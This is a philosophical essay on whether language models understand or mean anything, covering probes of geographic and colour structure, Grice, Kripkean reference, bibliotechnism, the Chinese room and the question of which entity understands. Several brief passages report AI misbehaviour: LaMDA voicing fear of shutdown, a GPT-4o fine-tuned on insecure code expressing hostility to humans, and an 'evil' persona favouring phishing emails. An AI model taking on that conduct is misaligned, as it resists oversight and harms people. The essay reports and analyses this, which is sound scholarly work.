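Whatever theory we adopt, it matters how much of the world's structure a model can recover from text. The evidence on geography is fairly strong. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Liétard and colleagues (2021), who tried to read from several models the coordinates of cities and countries and whether two countries share a border. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

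Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal vector at the place's name. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the probes explained about 91% of the variation in location among places worldwide that they had not been trained on, but only about 36% within New York City. The New York figure may be a better guide to how detailed the model's map is, because a model that only grouped places by country would get much of the world map right. Probes for time explained about 84% of the variation in when historical figures died.

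Colours have a structure too, since orange is more like red than green is. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that distances between models' vectors for colour words partly matched distances in a colour space designed to reflect how different colours look to people. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 a few colour names with codes giving their amounts of red, green and blue, and it did well at producing the codes for other colours. In a second test, they showed it small grids made of text characters, labelled with words such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could apply the words to new grids, even when the researchers had rotated all the grids, while smaller models could not.

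The examples in the prompt matter because a pattern of similarities doesn't always settle which colour is which. Suppose a model places four colours on a circle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. Turning the circle leaves all the distances between colours the same. Telling the model which point is red fixes the rotation, but flipping the circle over could still exchange green and blue. A second example, yellow, rules this out. Real colours are less evenly arranged, so their similarities alone would narrow the options further. The octopus may be in a comparable position, in that it could have learned nearly everything about how the castaways' words fit together and might need only a few labelled objects to connect the remaining words to things in the world.

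This makes the grounding problem look smaller but doesn't solve it for a model that never receives the examples. In the geography experiments, the researchers supplied the real coordinates when they trained the probes. As with Othello-GPT's board, the match matters only if the model's success depends on it. Millière and Buckner say it is controversial whether language models exploit matches with real-world structures. Even if a model does use its map to answer which of two cities is further north, someone who shares Butlin's doubt will say that the task was to produce the right word.

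Models trained on text also resemble models trained on images. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study by Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) that found similarities in structure between 12 language models and 14 image models. Huh and colleagues (2024) suggest that models of different kinds are converging because their data come from the same world. They tested whether the captions a language model places close together belong to pictures that an image model also places close together. Larger language models matched the image models more closely, but the best score was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Text and images share some structure, but a language model's arrangement of concepts is far from identical to an image model's.

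### Cameras, robots and tools

Many current models process images, and some control robots or use software tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images or a body are necessary or sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. On their view, letting the octopus look at a coconut would not be enough. They imagine a model that learns to predict complete recordings of what people see, hear and do. Its word "football" would be linked to images of the pitch and the movements of a kick, but the model would still be predicting data about other people's contact with the world. Such recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but they consider this a difference of degree.

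They apply the same reasoning to real systems. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned to match photographs with captions, and they doubt that its states are about anything beyond that task. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot carries out, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body adds nothing to the model's grounding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on SayCan follows from their theory, but their verdict on CLIP is harder to defend. If predicting text can favour states that track the situation behind it, matching pictures to captions should be able to do the same. A dog in front of the camera causes both the picture and the caption, so a state that tracks dogs would help CLIP match them efficiently. They object that CLIP's only standard is success at matching, but a base model likewise has no standard beyond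 success at predicting tokens. Either both can acquire states about dogs, or Coelho Mollo and Millière still need an argument for treating them differently.

The case that a model's internal states are about the world is strongest when the model is trained on action. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images, language and a robot's movements. Some of these models' internal states are kept in training because they help the robot choose actions that work. Whether an action works depends on what happens in the world, such as whether the robot drops a cup, regardless of what anyone writes or believes about it. Training on action also gives the states the connection between perception and action that Block required.

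A model that uses tools can also get information about the present. Suppose a chatbot can query a sensor that measures the thickness of the ice on a pond. When the sensor reads 3 cm, the chatbot answers that the ice will not hold a walker. After another week of frost the sensor reads 15 cm, and the answer changes. A model without tools has no such link to this pond, however much it has learned about ponds in general. The reading depends on the ice, although it still arrives as text and a sceptic can say that the model only relates one string to another. If developers also train the model on whether its advice proves correct, its states could acquire the function of tracking the ice through the sensor.

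Even then, the content might not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models trained under such unusual pressures may divide up the world in unfamiliar ways. A state that we label "thin ice" might have the function of tracking situations in which a warning earns a reward. Those could include thick ice with children on it and exclude thin ice that nobody is likely to cross.

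## Does meaning need a speaker who intends it?

Even if an activation inside a model is about thin ice, that does not establish what the model's words mean. If words mean something only when a speaker intends them to, a chatbot's sentence "The ice will not hold you" could still be meaningless.

### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

"The ice will not hold you" has a meaning in English that any competent reader can recognise. A parent who shouts it across a pond probably also means "Come back". The philosopher Paul Grice explained what a speaker means in terms of intentions. According to Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, Grice's analysis says that a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend:

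1. that an audience form a certain belief or respond in a certain way,
2. that the audience recognise this intention, and
3. that this recognition be part of the reason for the response.

A parent who tells a child that the ice is thin wants the child to believe it, and to believe it partly because the child can tell that the parent wants this. If the parent instead secretly left a broken piece of thin ice where the child would find it, the child might form the same belief, but the parent would not have told the child anything.

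A chatbot's sentence can also lead a reader to believe that the ice is thin. If the model has no intentions of the kind Grice describes, it means nothing by the sentence, but the sentence might still have its English meaning. In Leighton's example, someone who shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic means nothing by it, though most of us would say that the word still means fire.

### A bat in the window

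In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that a model's output has even this literal meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

They support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, although her words have a true reading that her listeners would naturally choose. What she said therefore seems to depend on which kind of bat she had in mind. The pond sentence raises the same problem, because English does not determine which ice "the ice" is or who "you" are.

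Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the problem extends beyond ambiguous and context-dependent words, because any string of letters could have meant something else. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English and is about footwear in Canadian English. On their view, the speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. These intentions can be implicit, so a child need not understand what a convention is, as long as a thought in the child's mind explains what the child says.

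If an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like the sentence about the bat, we would automatically read it as if somebody had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning we attribute to the trail "ersatz meaning", and think a chatbot's output has only this kind of meaning. Ersatz meaning can still be useful. When we ask a chatbot about flying mammals and its reply mentions a "bat", we learn most by taking the word to mean the animal.

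Their case for the second premise is weaker. They argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant, but this is true only of the starting vector, which attention then changes to fit the context. They also contrast Sita, who answers a question about the New York subway by recalling facts, with a model that only calculates which tokens go together. But when Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal features for Texas helped cause the answer. If those features are about Texas, the model has something like a thought that explains its output, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention.

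They could reply that the vectors are also open to many interpretations, since a transformer can process amino acids as easily as words. Their argument would then depend on whether a model's internal states have content, and it would give a sceptic no separate reason to call the output meaningless.

The first premise also allows an important exception. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an intention is needed to settle whether "Malik is quite tall" compares Malik with five-year-olds or with people in general, unless the output is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. Chatbots nearly always respond to a prompt, so users' prompts could resolve much of the ambiguity. This would not rebut the more general argument that only an intention can connect a string with a language.

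### Chains of reference

People can use a name to refer to something they know almost nothing about. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained this with chains of communication. Somebody names a person or thing, others learn the name and pass it on, and later uses refer to the same person or thing because a chain of speakers connects them to the original naming.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so the chain of past uses linking the name to Peano must determine whom Luke is talking about.

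A model trained on the same sentence seems to be in a similar position. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that its training data was written by people who already used "Peano" to refer to Peano. People who argue that text alone cannot connect words to things leave out this history and treat the data as bare strings. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, a word can inherit its reference from earlier uses even if the system that produces it cannot trace them.

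However, Kripke's account also requires that whoever picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. The name came from people talking about the emperor, but it now refers to the aardvark. A causal link to earlier uses is therefore not enough on Kripke's view, and it is unclear whether a language model has the intention he requires.

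### Weakening or dropping the intention

Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that whether a model can refer to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. Membership might require an implicit intention to follow the community's usage, and they leave open whether models can have one, so they reach no definite verdict on models. They compare models to Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" It seems natural to say that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example shows that words can refer without contact with the things they name, but it doesn't show that they can refer without intentions, because Izzy wants to get out.

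In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states like ours but argues that many of their words still refer. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, Kripke's condition is meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and a model's design does the same by making the model reproduce the patterns in its training text. Koch gives up Kripke's condition as stated and sets aside the question of whom the model itself is referring to.

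Suppose a user says that their aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon eats. This is a good test of Koch's proposal, because if the model's answer simply continued the usage in the training text, "Napoleon" would refer to the emperor. Koch could reply that the model's design also makes it continue the usage in the prompt. But the model might answer that Napoleon eats termites and died on Saint Helena. We could ask a person which Napoleon they meant. With the model, Koch would need another way to tell which usage it was continuing, or would have to allow that it had mixed the two.

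Other philosophers who think that a model's words can have meaning also disagree with Koch. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls the appeal to Kripke needlessly controversial. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that the model's output can be meaningful and true or false.

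Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of intention in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). Millière and Buckner describe this as an "austere" account, on which mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. Pepp supports it with cases of involuntary reference and with children's use of language. The account fits language models well, but it loses Kripke's simple explanation of how repeating "Napoleon" differs from giving the name to an aardvark.

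In the abstract of a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes "subjectivist" meaning, which comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words, from "consumerist" meaning, which comes from the language they use. Pepp argues that human speech has both kinds, that model output has only consumerist meaning, and that people who call a model's meaning an illusion recognise only subjectivist meaning.

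According to Millière and Buckner, Emma Borg similarly holds that a model's causal links to human language are enough to give its sentences their meaning in English. On this view, the model still lacks "original intentionality", a capacity to be about things that does not depend on anyone else's. Borg's position therefore does not attribute agency or conscious understanding to the model. It also only partly answers the bat example, because "A bat is stuck in the window" has both meanings in English, and something else has to determine which one applies on a particular occasion.

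### Meaning as in a printed book

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The word also refers to him in the printed copies of the biography, although the printing press has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the biographer's meaning basic and the printed copy's meaning derivative. They add that if a page fell out of the book and into a faulty photocopier, even the accidental copy would refer to Shakespeare. They defend bibliotechnism, the view that language models are likewise a technology for passing on what people have written.

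The obvious difficulty is that models produce new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with others from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and perhaps new, but it has a meaning, because the name and the structure both come from meaningful text. A program that picked single words at random could print the sentence about Shakespeare by luck. Lederman and Mahowald consider that string meaningless as a whole, because nothing about how its words fit together came from the original text.

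A sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." They suggest that a language model has to pass on the intelligibility of the text it learns from. A model that learns from sensible text produces sensible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics that usually accompany intelligibility. They imagine a language, English*, with the same sentences as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on English* could end up with the same weights and output as one trained on English. But a photocopier would also treat pages of English and English* in the same way, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. The natural conclusion is that a copy of an English* page means what the page means in English*,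 and that the output of a model trained on English* also has its English* meaning. Their example shows that the model doesn't determine what its words mean, which a supporter of bibliotechnism already accepts.

A better objection is that a model recombines text instead of copying it. A photocopied "bat" inherits its meaning from one original, but a model's "bat" depends on many sentences about animals and many about sport. We need some reason to say which of them it inherits its meaning from. The prompt can often provide that reason, since Lederman and Mahowald count it among the sources of a word's meaning. If the user asked about flying mammals, "bat" in the answer continues the animal use.

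On this view, most of a model's output has meaning, but the model makes no claims of its own. Like the name-swapping program, it could produce a new sentence that no one has asserted.

### Naming part of a new drawing

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own defence. They propose asking a model to draw a picture unlike any it has seen, using typed characters, then name its parts and describe the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a frozen pond with two cracks, names the left crack "Velm" and adds "Velm reaches the shore." The sentence seems meaningful, and the drawing shows whether it is true.

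"Velm" cannot have inherited its reference from the training text. A name inherits its reference through a chain of earlier uses that leads back to the thing it names, and nobody could have named this crack before the model drew it. If the training text happened to use "Velm" as the name of a village, inheritance would make the sentence about the village instead of the crack.

If the model draws a third crack further to the left, "Velm" should still refer to the original left-hand crack. This suggests that the name is not just short for "the left-hand crack", whose words have inherited meanings. A printed book can introduce a name too, but normally because its author decided what the name would stand for.

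Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the new name its reference:

- **The people who rate replies during post-training.** Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task well enough for their new names to have an equal claim to meaning.
- **The designers.** The designer of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought of. But one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
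- **The user.** A user might intend the name to refer to whatever the model describes. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but worry that it would also give meaning to marks that the wind made in the sand.

These objections rely on judgments about unusual cases, and a sceptic need not share them. Someone could hold that "Velm" refers to the crack when a user asked for the name, and to nothing when the prompt was random. Lederman and Mahowald also mention that one could accept inherited meaning for most output but deny that new names refer. The drawback is that a sentence like "Velm reaches the shore" would then express no claim, even if the model went on to answer every question about Velm correctly.

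Lederman and Mahowald themselves suggest that the model may intend "Velm" to apply to that part of the drawing. This relies on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Attributing this intention to the model would help predict how it will use "Velm" in later answers. But a model with its own intentions would not be just a technology like a library, so this solution is incompatible with bibliotechnism. The argument also assumes that models can do the task reliably, which they expected but did not test.

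Pepp's answer, as Millière and Buckner report it, requires only "basic reference". This is an ability to have a particular object in mind, and it comes before language and does not involve full beliefs or intentions. A model might have this ability through processing its input and its own output.

The drawing is an unusually good case for Pepp. It consists of tokens, so the model can attend to the crack itself, which it can't do with a crack in a real pond. Researchers could look for internal tags that link each name to its crack, like those Feng and Steinhardt found for people and countries. If swapping the tags made the model describe the right-hand crack when asked about Velm, the model would have an internal state that connects the name to a particular part of the drawing. Pepp could count such a state as basic reference, and an interpretationist could say that it is how the model's intention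 works. The experiment would make it harder to say that the name refers only because of the reader, but it wouldn't decide between these two views.

### Patterns that people have made

In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs ask instead why text produced by a statistical process makes sense to people at all. They answer that human understanding has already shaped the patterns in the text. People reuse phrases, associations and ways of telling a story that have helped others make sense of things, and written text preserves some of these. A model can recombine the patterns without any of the experience that produced them.

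Durt and colleagues compare a language to a glove that has taken its shape from the hands inside it and now guides how new hands move. A model's output looks like a hand moving in the glove, but the glove is empty. For example, Google's chatbot LaMDA produced a confession of "a very deep fear of being shut down", which convinced an engineer that it was sentient. They point out that a computer's fear of being shut down is an old cliché, familiar from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. We can understand the words of the confession without assuming that anyone is confessing.

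Most of Durt and colleagues' account is compatible with the other views, because it explains why the output makes sense rather than what determines its meaning. It even supports bibliotechnism, since patterns of use could plausibly carry the intelligibility of human text over into new sentences. It is also close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view in one respect, since it holds that words are mere letters and sounds until a reader or listener interprets them.

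Durt and colleagues' view competes with the interpretationist answer to the problem of new names. They think patterns explain a model's abilities better than understanding does, and an interpretationist attributes intentions only where they explain behavior well. Naming things is a familiar pattern, but to explain why the model keeps applying "Velm" to the same crack, the pattern would have to include keeping track of what a new name stands for. An explanation that appeals to such a pattern does not rule out an internal state that connects the name to the crack.

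### What is left without a speaker

Sentence meaning is the kind of meaning most likely to be possible without an agent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a string of letters does not determine which language it belongs to, but it is hard to see why only an intention could determine this. A model produces "The ice will not hold you" because people wrote English sentences for one another, and this history gives the output a connection to English that an ant's trail spelling the same words would lack. Established names can keep their reference for the same reason, if we accept Koch's or Pepp's change to Kripke's account.

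Without a speaker who intends it, what a sentence says on a particular occasion is less certain. If a user asks a model whether it is safe to walk across a certain pond tonight, the question determines which ice and which walker the model's answer is about. But if the model produces the same sentence from an empty prompt, the sentence may not refer to any particular ice, much like an example in a grammar book.

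Grice also recognised a kind of meaning that needs no speaker, as when smoke means fire. Lederman and Mahowald could not say what a model's text in general would indicate this way. But if a chatbot reads a sensor on the pond and reliably outputs the sentence only when the ice is thin, its output indicates thin ice much as smoke indicates fire.

On Grice's analysis, speaker meaning requires intention, so a model without intentions of its own cannot warn anybody, even if its output reads as a warning. Leighton argues that models can still take part in linguistic practice, because their output responds to challenges and corrections, but distinguishes this from being accountable for a claim. A person can supply the missing intention by adopting the model's words. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a warning and then sends it has warned the recipient.

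The difference matters whenever we draw conclusions from what a text leaves out. A reference letter that praises only punctuality counts against the colleague because we assume the writer chose what to include. If a chatbot drafted the letter from a prompt that mentioned only punctuality, we can infer nothing about the colleague from the omission until somebody reads the draft, decides it is enough and signs it.

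## If a model understands, what is it that understands?

Someone who signs a letter that a chatbot drafted takes responsibility for its claims but had no part in the processing that produced them. If that processing involved understanding, something other than the signer understood. Calling it "the model" leaves open whether it is a file of weights, a single forward pass, a conversation or the character that the user seems to be talking to. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment divided philosophers over a similar question decades before today's chatbots.

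### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. Most people would infer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could make such inferences, and some researchers claimed that they literally understood the stories.

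Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he identifies them only by their shapes. The people outside call what they send in "stories" and "questions", and what he hands out "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Since he has everything a computer would get from running the same rules as a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

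The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If programs can produce understanding, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So programs alone cannot produce understanding.

Defenders of the systems reply deny step 2 because they think Searle is only part of what runs the program, like the processor in a computer. In their view, the system that understands Chinese also includes the rulebook and the notes. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, he says, but still not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

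This answer assumes that Searle would understand whatever a system inside him understood. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one on paper. Searle considers the idea that his head would hold two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But his own ignorance of Chinese is no evidence for this claim about what the program contains.

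Defenders of the virtual-mind reply, such as David Cole, deny step 1. They argue that a running program might create a mind distinct from whatever runs it, just as a games console can run two characters, only one of whom speaks Chinese. Cole notes that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was, the answer wouldn't give Searle's height. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, drawing on different memories and denying that it knows any Chinese. If these are two minds, neither Searle nor the whole room can be identical with both.

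Cole's argument identifies who would understand if anyone did. It doesn't show that anyone does, since a novelist can answer letters in the names of two characters with incompatible memories without either character understanding anything. Roger Penrose objects to the reply more generally, finding it very implausible that if the whole population of India did the calculations, a disembodied understanding would arise without affecting anyone's consciousness. The idea that billions of cells, none of which knows any English, understand English together also sounds implausible. The forum post *A Chinese Room Containing a Stack of Stochastic Parrots* applies this point to transformers, arguing that even if a single layer only recombines statistics, that doesn't settle what a hundred layers can do.

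### A room full of matrices

Suppose the rulebook now contains the weights of a transformer. Searle looks up a row of numbers for each Chinese symbol, multiplies and adds, and writes the resulting vectors on scrap paper. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses about 16 billion weights for each token, so at one multiplication a second he would need about 500 years per token. At the end he would understand no more Chinese than before, so step 2 is no less plausible.

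Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the intuition behind the Chinese room depends on imagining fixed rules that somebody wrote, and symbols that are related only as those rules state. In a trained model, the vectors for "mountain" and "river" have relations that nobody wrote down. Kim adds that the man in the room can't tell whether a question is about emotions or geography. Some models have a limited ability to identify what they are processing. When a researcher added a concept to the activations, the best model named it about 20% of the time. A study of 21 open models, however, found no sign that they had privileged knowledge of their own linguistic abilities.

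Suppose next that somebody replaces the numbers for "Spanish" on the scrap paper with those for "French", as Anthropic's researchers did inside Claude. The room's answer would change from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and Searle would notice only that some numbers had changed. We have to explain the new answer by what is on the paper, and Searle's knowledge or ignorance doesn't help. Experiments can therefore test whether the Chinese subsystem contains more than a record of which squiggle follows which.

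Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and declares Searle's argument dead, because learned vectors give a program semantics as well as syntax. In its example, a vector records how deadly and how fast an animal is, so "rattlesnake" is (8, 3) and "tiger" is (10, 10). This conclusion is hasty, because the reader supplies the labels "deadly" and "fast", just as we labelled the toy model's numbers "water" and "money". The essay adds that models with cameras can connect words to things. Searle had argued that if a camera's output reached him as a string of digits, he would only have more symbols to process. Like his answer to the systems reply, this argument relies on what the man in the room can tell.

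Searle could also be wrong about language models even if he is right that a program alone isn't enough for understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's states are about the world partly because of how training selected them. If so, understanding would require a suitable history as well as a suitable program, and a trained model could have both.

Kim wants to replace the yes-or-no question with three: how well a system's states reflect the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. Kim scores the Chinese room high on experience and near zero on the other two. But this profile combines the man's experience with the rulebook's lack of structure. To score a language model, we would first have to choose which part of it, or which larger system containing it, to score.

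### Five candidates

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calls this the individuation problem, the question of which processes in language models belong to the same mind. We ordinarily expect something that understands a subject to remember and combine what it has learned, correct its own mistakes, and give similar answers when we rephrase a question. The table applies these tests to five candidates.

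| | Memory | Unity | Correcting its own errors | Stability across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | All that training left, nothing from the conversation | One set of numbers, in use in many conversations at once | Only through further training | The numbers stay the same, but behaviour varies greatly |
| One forward pass | Reads the cache, then ends | A single calculation | None | Covers one prompt only |
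| The running conversation | The text so far and its cached states | Attention links the passes | Possible until the conversation ends | Fairly good, but some prompts cause abrupt changes |
| The character | Whatever the conversation and the weights supply | A consistent set of traits | Possible, if it suits the role | Good for a few characters, poor for most |
| Model, users and language community | Very large | Loose | Good, mostly thanks to people | Doesn't depend on any one prompt |

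Someone who says that a model understands chemistry probably means that the weights do. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers denies that we talk to the weights. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his reasons are that a model is an abstract function that need not run anywhere, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves very differently in different contexts. The lack of change seems a weak reason to deny that the weights understand, since a Finn still understands Finnish while asleep. But a sleeping Finn can wake up, whereas a file of weights does nothing until other software runs it, so the weights seem more like knowledge than like something that has knowledge.

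The hardware is an even worse candidate for the thing that understands. Successive parts of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may serve many conversations at once.

A single forward pass has some claim to be what understands, because Claude's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin all took place within one. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that if anything in these systems is conscious, the only plausible candidates are single passes and the hardware. But a pass yields only one token, and "The ice will not hold you" takes several. If each pass understood separately, the sentence would be the work of several successive understanders, each of which existed only long enough to add one token.

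Birch doubts that a conversational partner lasts longer than a single forward pass. On this view, the partner who seems to persist is an illusion, because successive passes share only the transcript and the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the passes also share the cached keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, which has 8 key-value heads in each of 80 layers, the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to the 100 earlier tokens, and each link carries 128 numbers. These links can carry plans. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and attention carried it forward.

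Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights already determine everything in the cache, since software can rebuild it from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the cache can be rebuilt, but think that rebuilding it brings back the same mental states, if there are any. The same argument would also count against human memory. A full record of everything a person had ever sensed, together with a copy of the brain they were born with, might determine all their present memories, but we wouldn't conclude that memory links their days too weakly.

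Chalmers also favours the conversation, but ties the conversational partner to a thread of memory that can survive a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin think a new model brings a new mind, because it can't use the old model's cache. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have the words but not the old model's plan for the line, and might end it with "grew into a lifelong habit". Their view seems to fit understanding better, because a weak model that takes over from a strong one halfway through a proof may not grasp the proof, even though it can continue the transcript.

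Unlike fixed weights, a conversation can also change in response to evidence. Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if it can change in the face of strong counter-evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that activations do change when a user supplies new information, even though the weights stay the same. If a user explains that the ice is 20 cm thick rather than 2 cm, the model's advice can change. The change is a correction only if the model also keeps right answers when users object to them, and it is usually lost when the conversation ends.

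### The character and the wider system

Murray Shanahan describes a chatbot's conversation as role play. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats the model as a simulator that generates a set of characters "in superposition", meaning that the text so far fits several of them. Each new token rules some out. The word "I" in a reply refers to a character, and the model doesn't understand medicine just because it plays a doctor, any more than an actor would.

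Beckmann and Butlin argue that some characters are more stable than this suggests. They cite Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in one model, while the other two models required eight and 19. The main direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian, which are close to the usual Assistant, to roles such as ghost and demon. Characters can also appear without anyone asking for them. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave violent advice and expressed hostility to humans in answers on unrelated subjects.

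*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters can have minds that persist, and that they emerge from the exchange between user and model. It compares them to characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons, which two players sustain by each keeping track of what the other has in mind. But although a player can have a character walk onto ice that the player knows is thin, a character who is an engineer can calculate a load correctly only if the player can. The character may have its own opinions and preferences, but its abilities have to come from the player, and the same seems true of a model and the characters it plays.

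The fifth candidate includes the user. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that neither the user nor the model alone fully determines how a conversation develops. That is also true of two people talking, and we don't usually conclude that the pair understands as a third thing. The wider system corrects errors well, but mostly because people in it notice them, and in those cases it is the people who understand.

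A better case would be one where a group can do something that none of its members can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a story by Mickevich in which students pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. The story's hero concludes that simulated thinking isn't thinking, but a defender of the systems reply would say that the group understood the sentence. A language community gives a model's words much of their meaning, but it doesn't follow that the community is what understands them.

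### Beliefs and desires

A candidate would be more convincing if it had beliefs and desires of its own. For Chalmers, a system has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has real beliefs and desires. This leaves open whether it actually has them. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this approach avoids the interesting question because it omits experience.

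Other philosophers look for beliefs inside the model. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for an internal state to count as something like a belief:

1. Accuracy: it generally tracks the truth.
2. Coherence: it is consistent with the model's other states of this kind.
3. Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects.
4. Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

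Current methods don't meet this standard. The truth probes that did worse than chance on negated sentences fail on coherence. A probe that actually detects whether words belong together would correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Rome is the capital of France" false. But it would also label "Paris is not the capital of France" true and "Rome is not the capital of France" false, getting both negations wrong. This failure shows that the probes are poor, but it doesn't show that the model has no beliefs.

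Degrees of belief are just as hard to measure. Keeling and Street, whom Millière and Buckner also cite, find fault with all three usual methods:

- Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, but its reply depends partly on a random draw.
- They can count how often it repeats an answer, but that depends on settings such as temperature, which affect the draw and not the model's own calculation.
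- They can use the probabilities of tokens, but "No, it's too thin" and "The ice won't hold" express much the same belief in different tokens.

A model's apparent beliefs may also depend on the character it is playing. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that a direction for whether the model treats a claim as true responds differently depending on the character. A direction for preferences was strongly active for creative writing when the model played the ordinary Assistant, and for writing phishing emails when it played an "evil" character. The Assistant's reactions in the J-space to a dangerous dose of Tylenol might likewise belong to the character. A search for the model's own beliefs could therefore find only the character's.

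Goldstein and Levinstein think there is good evidence that models have internal representations, but not that they have beliefs and desires. They think the most serious problem for attributing beliefs and desires to a model is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change its behaviour. One solution is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing them all. The second solution attributes the beliefs to the weights, but we would need independent evidence of what the model believes, because otherwise any inconsistency could count as a lie.

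Agents that write software strengthen the case for attributing desires to language models. They break a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans, and it is natural to say that such an agent wants the tests to pass and believes there is a bug. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that users set these goals, that each session starts from nothing, and that the behaviour comes from several layers of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. But most employees also work toward goals set by others, and some products now keep notes between sessions. The third objection is harder to answer, because a mere collection of tendencies gives us no reason to attribute a desire to any one thing.

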